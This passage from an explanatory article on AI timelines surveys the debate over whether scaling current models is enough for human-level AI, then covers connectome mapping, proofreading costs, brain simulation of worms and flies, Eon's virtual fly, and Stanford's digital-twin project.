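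The Lean proofs give Marcus some support. A neural network proposed the steps, and Lean, a symbolic program, checked that each was correct. But the network is still a general language model, and it uses Lean as a tool, much as a human mathematician does. Marcus looks right if "architecture" means the whole system, but much less so if it means the network.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes nearly the opposite view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said he still believed, as he had in 2017, that computing power, plenty of good data, long training and a suitable goal matter far more than clever techniques. He thought broad training and long contexts might take AI most of the way to human level even if nobody solved continual learning. Anthropic sells systems built this way, so it benefits if they are enough, just as LeCun's and Sutskever's companies benefit if they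 fall short.

Results since then fit Amodei's view better than his critics'. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it is much better at some things than others.

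Sutskever expected scaling to keep working and still leave something out, so fast progress does not refute him. His view would look wrong if present methods produced a system that learned an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a person does. Amodei's would look wrong if scores on real work stopped rising well short of human level despite much more training, but neither has happened.

The last large survey of researchers on this question was published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came out before the first Remote Labor Index results and more than a year and a half before the Riemann proof. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time.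 Training models to reason through reinforcement learning was still new when the survey was published, so some of the sceptics may count the systems of late 2026 as the new approach they thought was necessary.

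## Mapping the brain's wiring

If present methods do fall short, the brain is one place to look for a better design. Anyone who wanted to copy a brain, or work out its design in detail, would probably start with a connectome, a map of all the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have finished connectomes of worms and fruit flies. For mice and people, they have mapped only samples of about a cubic millimetre and checked only a small share of the neurons in them.

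### How researchers make a connectome

A wiring map needs very sharp images. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart, so most teams use electron microscopes, which use electrons instead of light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that each point in the 3D image should be no more than 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 20 nanometres, an image of a human brain would have about 1.5 × 10^20 points, as many as a map of the Earth's surface with pixels less than 2 millimetres wide.

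Researchers first kill the animal and fix its brain tissue with chemicals that hold the cells' structure in place. They then stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. Damage at this stage can spoil years of later work. Berg, Beckett and colleagues examined 44 stained specimens with X-rays and used the best one to map a male fruit fly's nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025).

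Next they have to expose the inside of the tissue one very thin layer at a time. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) spent 12 days cutting about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 27,972 slices, each around 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row, because software can often follow an axon across one missing slice but not across many. Berg's team instead cut the fly into 66 thicker slabs. A microscope scanned the surface of each slab, an ion beam shaved off about 8 nanometres, and the microscope scanned the new surface.

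Imaging is slow even with several microscopes. Five microscopes took six months to photograph the mouse tissue, and seven took 13 months to photograph the fly. The mouse images came to 2 petabytes (2 × 10^15 bytes).

Software then lines up the images and traces the cells. The alignment has to be accurate because a fold in one slice can shift everything near it and make an axon seem to end. Neural networks then group the points that belong to the same cell, and other networks detect synapses, of which they found 524 million in the mouse tissue. After checking small samples by hand, Bae and colleagues estimated that 96% of these detections were real and that the software had found 89% of the true synapses.

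The last step is proofreading, in which people correct places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged parts of different neurons. Even a very low error rate per image causes trouble. A millimetre of axon can pass through 50,000 layers of 20 nanometres each, so software that lost track of it only once in 10,000 layers would still break it in about five places.

### Why correction costs so much in mammals

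Proofreading has accounted for more than 95% of the cost of mapping mammal brains with electron microscopes, according to an estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. Fly neurons take much less time to proofread. Berg's 29 proofreaders spent about 44 person-years on them over three years, or roughly half an hour per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. Correcting the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the mouse cortex, takes around 40 hours.

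Mouse neurons are bigger than fly neurons and have more complicated branches. A mouse brain has about 20 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly's nervous system, so the software has much more wiring to trace. Most of the difficulty comes from the axons. In the mouse tissue, the software traced dendrites well enough that 99% of the synapses it assigned to a receiving cell were correct. The axons of excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, tend to be thinner and can run for many millimetres. The longest that Bae and colleagues corrected was 18.9 millimetres long and made 2,483 output synapses.

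Each axon needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections. A full-time proofreader extending axons can make 400 to 600 corrections a week, so the axons that need the most take about two weeks. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million working years. This estimate is too high for the nearby branches, because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest cells to trace, but it leaves out the long-distance branches.

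A laboratory can speed up imaging by buying more microscopes and tracing by buying more chips, but correction has depended on hiring and training people or finding volunteers. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes another map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, on which citizen scientists worked alongside neurobiologists and paid teams.

### From 302 neurons to 166,691

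John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome in 1986, covering the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They traced every branch by hand and combined images from several worms.

Mapping the wiring of larger animals had to wait for better software. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) dates the first insect connectome to 2023. That was of a fruit fly larva with about 3,000 neurons. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons.

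*Cell* published Berg's map of the male fly on 3 September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map includes the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain through the neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

The mouse and human samples are larger in volume than the fly's, but their maps are much less complete. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, used the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of "asking for the impossible". The mouse project, MICrONS, went a long way towards mapping that much wiring. But by September 2024 its proofreaders had corrected the axons of only 1,433 neurons, and not all to their full length.

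The human tissue came from the temporal cortex of a patient having surgery for epilepsy, and its volume is about a millionth of a whole brain's. The original release included 104 corrected neurons. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, much less than for a mouse neuron, probably because the human sample is a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick and most axons soon leave it.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Volume (mm³) | Neurons corrected or traced by hand |
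|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 | Under 0.01 | All |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | Over 50 million | Under 0.1 | All |
| Human cortex sample, 2024 | About 16,000 | 150 million | 1.05 | 104 |
| Mouse cortex sample, 2025 | About 120,000 | 524 million | About 1 | 1,433 with corrected axons |
| Male fly nervous system, 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million | 0.054 | All |

Projects count synapses differently, so their totals are hard to compare. In flies, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites. Berg's software detected 46 million sending sites connected to 312 million receiving ones, and the table gives the larger number. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, puts the male fly's synaptic connections at 124 million.

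The gap between 312 million and 124 million is mostly due to incomplete tracing. Berg and colleagues traced the neurons on both sides of only 40.1% of the connections they detected, or about 125 million. Much of the rest lies on about 85 million stray fragments, mostly tiny twigs with very few synapses. So the map is complete in that it includes essentially every neuron the team could trace, but it doesn't include every connection. It probably still shows two neurons joined by dozens of synapses as connected, but it could easily lack a link of only one or two synapses.

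### How much bigger the mouse and human brains are

A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system, and a human brain, with 86 billion, has about 516,000 times as many. The differences in volume are larger. The mouse brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, is about 9,000 times as large as the fly's nervous system, and the human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is about 22 million times as large. Microscopes have to scan all of that volume, so comparing neuron counts understates how much more imaging the larger brains require.

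The MICrONS sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, so mapping a whole mouse brain would take about 500 such blocks, and mapping a human brain would take 1.2 million.

Storing the images is also an obstacle, though a smaller one than correction. With points 10 nanometres wide, images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (10^18 bytes) and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. By one estimate, all the digital storage in the world came to about 16,000 exabytes in 2025. One compression method has shrunk such images 128-fold without making them harder to trace. That would bring the images of a human brain down to 16 to 22 exabytes, which is within reach of the largest technology companies.

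### The fall in cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall in roughly 40 years. Both figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading.

Better software explains much of this progress. In an early project on the adult fly brain, people needed about 11 hours to trace a neuron by hand. Berg's team spent about half an hour correcting each neuron that software had already traced.

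The $100 figure applies only to small animals. For rodents, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. Schons also co-wrote Zanichelli's report, which gives a somewhat lower figure for pyramidal neurons: $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour, or $500 to $1,000 through a company that offers the service. By either estimate, a mouse neuron costs several times as much as a fish neuron, and a mouse has hundreds of times as many neurons as a fly.

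### Letting software make the corrections

Some mistakes are easy for a program to recognise. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a set of rules for finding false merges. For example, an axon branch that doubles back towards the cell body probably belongs to another neuron, so the program cuts it off. Bae and colleagues used this approach to make more than 164,000 corrections across the mouse sample. However, it mostly removes pieces that don't belong, and people spent the most time extending axons.

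Berg and colleagues trained a program called AutoProof on their own proofreaders' decisions about which pieces to join. They accepted only its most confident suggestions, which had an estimated error rate of 3%. The program attached about 200,000 stray fragments, which would have taken a person about four years, but this raised the map's completeness by only 1.3%.

A larger gain may come from PATHFINDER, which Google introduced in 2025. It assembles many possible versions of each neuron and uses a neural network to score whether each has a realistic shape. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders can get through 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Schons gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours, compared with 1.25 million without the 84-fold increase.

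That would bring correction down to about the same cost as imaging. PATHFINDER achieved this on very good images, and it has not yet been shown to work as well on other tissue and other microscopes. But corrected neurons serve as training data for the next program, so there is a good chance that correction will keep getting cheaper.

### Making the tissue bigger

Expansion microscopy avoids the need for an electron microscope by enlarging the brain tissue. Researchers soak a slice in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, similar to the absorbent material in nappies. They then loosen the tissue's own structure and add water. The gel swells, pulling the molecules apart evenly so that their arrangement stays the same. At 20-fold expansion, an axon 50 nanometres wide becomes a micrometre wide, which a light microscope can resolve.

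In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues showed that their method, LICONN, can produce images good enough to trace wiring. It matched the accuracy of electron microscopy on small pieces of mouse cortex and hippocampus, although people still had to correct the tracing. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, so a single microscope would need about nine months of nonstop imaging for a full cubic millimetre.

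That compares well with the five electron microscopes and six months that MICrONS needed. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, are still about 6 to 12 times as fast as LICONN. But advanced electron microscopes can cost up to $10 million each, while LICONN used a fairly inexpensive standard microscope.

Researchers can also attach glowing labels to particular proteins in expanded tissue. LICONN used these labels to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells. Gap junctions are about 2 nanometres across and hard to pick out with an electron microscope.

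### Barcodes for neurons

Most tracing errors matter because software has to follow each axon without a break. If every neuron carried its own label from end to end, a program could join the pieces on either side of a gap by matching their labels.

The non-profit E11 Bio is developing such labels from proteins. A virus carries the genes for a set of marker proteins into the living brain, and each neuron makes a random subset of them. After the animal's death, researchers stain the tissue for one group of markers after another. The combination they find in a piece of axon works as a barcode for its neuron.

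With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so some 2,400 neurons would share each barcode. This would usually do no harm, because neurons with the same barcode would be far apart. A neuron connected to 5,000 others would have only about a 0.015% chance of sharing its barcode with any of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million human neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and that their positions could often be used to tell them apart.

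The practical problems are bigger than the mathematical one. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches at best 5% to 20% of the brain's cells, and a map needs nearly all of them. Markers can also spread unevenly, so the far end of an axon seems to have a different barcode from its cell body. And since only living neurons can make the proteins, a human map would require putting the virus into a person's brain before death, so barcodes look much more promising for mice than for people.

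### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells and where they touch, but almost nothing about the molecules that determine what a connection does. The most important of these molecules are probably receptors, the proteins on the receiving cell that respond to the chemical transmitter released at a synapse. The same transmitter can have opposite effects depending on the receptor. Glutamate, for example, usually excites neurons in the human brain but often inhibits them in flies.

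Software can recover some of this information. Berg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a synapse's appearance which of seven transmitters it uses, then assigned each neuron the most common prediction across its synapses. They had too little data to check the predictions for serotonin and octopamine, so they marked those results as unclear. Even when the transmitter is known, the receptor still has to be identified.

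The map also doesn't show ion channels, the membrane channels that open when a neuron fires. Their types and numbers affect how easily the cell fires and how quickly it recovers, so two neurons with the same shape and connections could respond differently to the same input. Expansion microscopy may eventually help map them. Researchers have labelled about 20 proteins in one piece of expanded tissue, but nobody has come close to doing that for a whole mammal brain.

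Other signals don't follow the wiring. Neurons release substances such as dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift through the tissue and affect cells that have no synapse with the sender. Brains use hundreds of these signals, but researchers have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15. These sensors work in living animals, so the data would have to come from a separate experiment.

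A connectome also records a single moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and axons and dendrites can grow new branches over days or weeks. Since learning depends largely on such changes, the rules that govern them may matter as much as the wiring. Mapping a brain destroys it, so researchers can't map the same brain before and after it learns something. Comparing maps of different animals helps only to a limited extent, because each animal's experience shapes its synapses differently.

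## From a wiring map to a working brain

Researchers who have a complete map of a brain must still build a model that behaves like the animal, and even a working model may not explain why the animal behaves as it does. The developers of a large language model, for example, know every weight and can run the network exactly, but can explain only part of what it does. Neuroscientists have less to work with, since they have complete wiring maps for a few small animals and no model that behaves like any of them in more than a handful of situations.

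Copying a brain requires a map and a working model, but people could do it without understanding either. They would need that understanding to use the brain's design in an AI system, though they might get it without a complete map.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. They call it an emulation if it does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Many researchers use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neurons.

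Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct its writer's brain. Someone who writes for an hour a day for 50 years, at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for typing, produces about 80 megabytes. Storing the strengths of the brain's synapses takes at least 100 terabytes, over a million times as much. A huge number of different brains could therefore have produced the same diary.

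Simulations can still be useful, and human-level AI does not have to emulate a brain. But a model that matches an animal's behaviour in familiar situations may work differently inside, and so may fail in unfamiliar ones.

Zanichelli and colleagues also rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten features. No model scored well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

### The worm problem

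The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* has been public since 1986, and researchers have since made about ten more complete maps, covering both sexes and several stages of growth. The worm has only 302 neurons, so computing power is hardly an obstacle to modeling it. Yet 40 years later, nobody has a model that behaves like the worm across many situations. A real worm looks for food, backs away from harmful chemicals, mates, sleeps and learns which smells go with a meal.

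Modeling the worm's brain is difficult partly because a wiring map leaves out so much, including receptors and chemical signals. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage also rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, so a model has to get the size and timing of those changes right for each cell.

Researchers can now record about half of the worm's neurons at once, and models have improved. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing connected detailed models of worm neurons to a simulated body in a 3D environment. The neurons responded to what the body sensed and controlled its movement. The model worm zigzagged towards an attractive target much as real worms do. This is an advance, but it covers only a small part of what a worm does.

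A shortage of people may explain some of the delay. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Even so, enough computing power and a complete wiring map of the worm have been available for decades without anyone producing a working copy.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

The fruit fly has given more encouraging results, at least for particular circuits. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from the map of the female fly's brain as simple integrate-and-fire units. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's predicted transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the receiving neuron. They took the other properties from earlier work and adjusted only one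 number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

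Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies. They bred flies in which light could switch on one chosen type of neuron, a technique called optogenetics, and tested 106 types. With each type firing 50 times a second, the model predicted that 11 would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect also lifted the proboscis.

The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but always guessing "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 of the 106 had any effect. Finding 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive. The model also made a correct new prediction, that activating a poorly understood group of taste neurons would make flies less willing to eat weak sugar but would not stop them from eating strong sugar.

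Some of the errors show what the model lacks. Its neurons are all silent until something activates them, so inhibiting them has no effect. In a real brain, one inhibitory neuron can silence another and so let a third start firing. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom. The model also failed to predict the importance of Usnea, another cell type involved in feeding. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the cell, so Usnea seems to rely on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

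In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in some of the missing information by training. They modeled a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The map fixed which neurons connected and how many synapses they shared. That left 734 numbers to estimate, such as how quickly each cell type responds and how strong a single synapse is between two types. Without the map, there would have been more than a million.

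Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network on video to work out which way things were moving, using the same methods that AI developers use. A small second network read the answer from the neurons' activity, but it received only the activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. They used no recordings from real neurons in training, so they could test the network against such recordings.

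The researchers trained 50 versions of the network from different starting points and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. They also identified the T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors, as earlier experiments had.

The most useful part of the study is its comparison with simpler versions of the network. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, the network still predicted responses to brightness well, but it predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. This is probably because detecting direction depends on how quickly each cell responds, which the map does not show. Networks trained on the same task but given only the connections between cell types, not the detailed wiring, predicted neural activity poorly. Both the wiring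 and the task were therefore necessary, so the method can be used only if someone knows what the circuit is for.

Researchers sometimes try to work that out from the wiring. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to argue that these cells respond to the orientation of lines and edges, and so help the fly to see shapes. This is closer to understanding than a simulation is, because it gives a reason for the wiring. But it was a prediction when Seung published it, and only recordings from those cells can confirm it.

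### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and the video drew a lot of attention. Shiu is Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote Zanichelli's report.

According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team combined existing parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model, and NeuroMechFly, a physical model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes information between brain and body. Sugar on a virtual leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The activity of a few output neurons then makes the body turn, move forward, groom or eat.

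Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control individual leg movements, not the brain model. Eon compares this to driving a car, in which the brain has the steering wheel and pedals but does not run the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and calls some of these choices somewhat arbitrary. Eon uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body. The visual model was also running, but it had little effect on what the fly did.

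The virtual fly also can't learn, because its synapses don't change strength. It has no hunger, hormones or memory of what it has just done, whereas a real fly may ignore sugar when full. Eon acknowledges these gaps and says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading a lifelike virtual animal can be. They connected a model of the worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a virtual fly's body. Signals from the body's 148 sensors went to the worm's sensory neurons through randomly chosen connections. The researchers then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. Although worms have no legs, the resulting animal walked like a real fly.

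The trained network did all the learning, and the worm's wiring only had to supply activity that was varied enough. Brunton and colleagues think randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well, but they did not report testing this.

Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon used, made a similar criticism of Eon's fly. He said in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the same body in this way might make it walk. Eon had not published enough detail for him to tell whether its model was any better. Shiu partly agreed, saying the fly was not a "full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

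This criticism is strongest for walking, since the controllers would produce realistic steps whatever brain was steering. It is weaker for feeding, because Shiu and colleagues had already shown that the sugar response depends on the real wiring and had tested the model in living flies. Eon could settle much of the argument by running the same virtual fly with its brain wiring shuffled. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested a similar comparison in comments to The Transmitter.

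The new map of the male fly led to more demonstrations in September 2026, including virtual flies that seemed to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not really connect the senses to movement through the fly's brain. For example, the creator of the Beat Saber fly admitted that the fly had trained heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

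### A microprocessor that nobody could explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether neuroscientists could understand a system if they had all the data they wanted. They applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I computer. Engineers know exactly how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check the answers.

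Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Because people know how a transistor behaves, the map was enough to build a simulation that ran real software. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They could record every transistor at every moment and repeat an experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.

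They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the other 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do small, general operations that one game happens to need at the start and another does not, though a researcher might wrongly conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

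The other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as the activity of a visual neuron might, but those transistors had no direct role in producing brightness. A method for finding common patterns in the activity did identify the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. However, none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is how an engineer would explain the chip.

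The experiment has limits. A chip has no evolutionary history and never rewires itself, and its transistors are much more alike than neurons are. Starting up a game is also an odd behaviour to study. Jonas and Kording mostly ran standard analyses on whatever the chip did, whereas a good experimenter would have designed inputs to test particular ideas, for example by giving the chip two numbers and looking for the part that adds them.

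Their result is still evidence that more data alone will not bring understanding. They had a perfect map, complete recordings and a working model, but could not explain the chip with the usual methods. Researchers also need the right concepts for what the parts might be doing, such as registers and instructions in a processor. Lappalainen and colleagues succeeded partly because they already knew that their circuit detects motion. For most of the human brain, nobody can describe the task that precisely.

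The result is less discouraging for people who only want to copy a brain. The chip's map was enough to build a working copy, even though the analyses failed to explain how the chip worked. But that was possible because every transistor follows simple, known rules, and neuroscientists don't have equally good rules for neurons.

### What recordings and interventions add

Recordings help researchers find those rules. A map may show that two neurons share 20 synapses, and recordings can show how the second neuron responds when the first is active. Researchers can use some recordings to set a model's unknown numbers and keep others back to test it.

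Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of neural activity researchers can record per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling them apart. The table compares the wiring that researchers have mapped with the activity they can record.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
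| Worm | All | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | About a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

The largest recordings mostly use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active. It usually captures 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch individual spikes in many neurons. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal's head often has to stay still. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future, whereas researchers can take as long as they need to map dead tissue.

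Recordings alone can also mislead. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can test this by making one neuron fire, or silencing it, and watching what the other does. A full set of such measurements would give what some researchers call an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences every other.

The worm is the best example so far. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and recorded the responses of the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. Researchers had had a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring for decades, but the results often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because some neurons influenced each other through chemical signals that bypass synapses. The measurements predicted the worm's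 spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

Similar experiments could settle a disagreement about how widely activity spreads in the fly's brain. Network studies of its wiring have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread throughout the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead predicts that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. Both conclusions come from the same kind of map, so deciding between them will require activating neurons in real flies.

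Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring maps, recordings and intervention data from the same small animals, learning how structure determines function, and then using those rules to interpret maps of larger brains. This is sensible because nobody can record every neuron in a mouse brain. But the rules may not carry over to larger brains, since even the same transmitter can act differently in flies and people.

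### Stanford's digital twin

A Stanford project starts with living people instead. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the university announced on 2 November 2026 that it would collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The researchers will use the scans to train an AI model of human brain activity. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

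Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the project needs two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where the brain is active to within about a millimetre but are too slow to show exactly when. A wearable helmet detects the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce, which show timing to the millisecond but location much less precisely. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to everyday scenes, do memory and attention tasks, and describe what they experienced.

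The researchers want the model to predict how a brain will respond to new situations and eventually to medical treatment. For example, they hope to learn where a doctor should stimulate a diseased brain to bring it closer to a healthy state. They could do this without emulating anyone's brain. In Zanichelli's terms, the model would be a simulation, because it would learn to match the scans and people's behaviour while the wiring that produces them remained unknown.

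However, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) offers the more ambitious hypothesis that a model matching both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in more detail than either scanner can measure. The institute hopes the detail will rival that of recordings from inside the brain.

There are good reasons to doubt this. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns of activity in them could produce the same scan. Lappalainen's networks also predicted neural activity poorly when they had a task but no detailed wiring, which the Stanford model will also lack. But the Stanford model will have thousands of hours of recordings, which Lappalainen's networks did not use, and "more detail than a scanner" could still mean groups of thousands of neurons.

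As of 11 November 2026, the team was waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants. It plans to test the model on scans kept out of training and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. To check the finer detail, the team would also need recordings from inside human brains, which researchers can usually get only from patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

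## What brain research says about timing

Progress in neuroscience can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if human-level AI depends on that progress. In their 2011 article, Allen and Greaves argued that none of their three routes to the software (understanding the brain, duplicating it or starting from scratch) would succeed by 2045, but they did not quite claim that human-level AI depends on neuroscience. Kurzweil had picked 2045 for the "singularity", a time when machines would improve so fast that people could no longer follow.

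### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They thought evolution had refined each of the brain's circuits separately, whereas a computer's memory has billions of identical transistors. They concluded that understanding the brain was "getting harder as we learn more".

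They also thought that discoveries come too irregularly to extrapolate. According to AI Impacts, one of their examples was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses through use. Duplicating a brain would face the same problem, because a scan is of little use without knowing how the parts behave. They expected the brake to slow AI research as well.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He argued that the brain must reuse a fairly small set of designs, because a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes and the design has to fit in the genome. By his count, the genome holds about 50 million bytes once its repeated sequences are compressed, and roughly half of that concerns the brain. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the repeated modules connect, then use those methods in AI.

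Kurzweil was at least partly right about the repetition. Lappalainen and colleagues needed only 64 cell types to describe tens of thousands of neurons in the fly's motion-detecting circuits. Other parts of the fly's brain are less repetitive. Researchers have sorted the neurons of the female fly's brain into more than 8,000 types, averaging about 16 neurons each.

But a short design can still be very hard to understand, as Jonas and Kording found with the 1975 processor they studied. The genome is a set of instructions for growing a brain, and nobody can tell from them what a circuit does. One reader of Kling's post objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. A theory like that could speed up neuroscience too, but nobody can say when one will come.

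In the fifteen years since the article, brain mapping has shown little sign of slowing, and its cost per neuron has kept falling. Understanding of the brain has advanced much more slowly, as Allen and Greaves expected. Their view of the third route, AI research, has held up worst. They thought it was not improving exponentially, but effective compute has since grown about tenfold a year, and AI has helped prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. AI Impacts raised a more basic objection to the article, that slow progress toward a distant goal doesn't show whether anyone will reach it by a particular date.

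### Flight without copying birds

Allen and Greaves's bird comparison leaves out how people learned to fly. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes because the models can finish a sentence as a person would without processing information the way a brain does.

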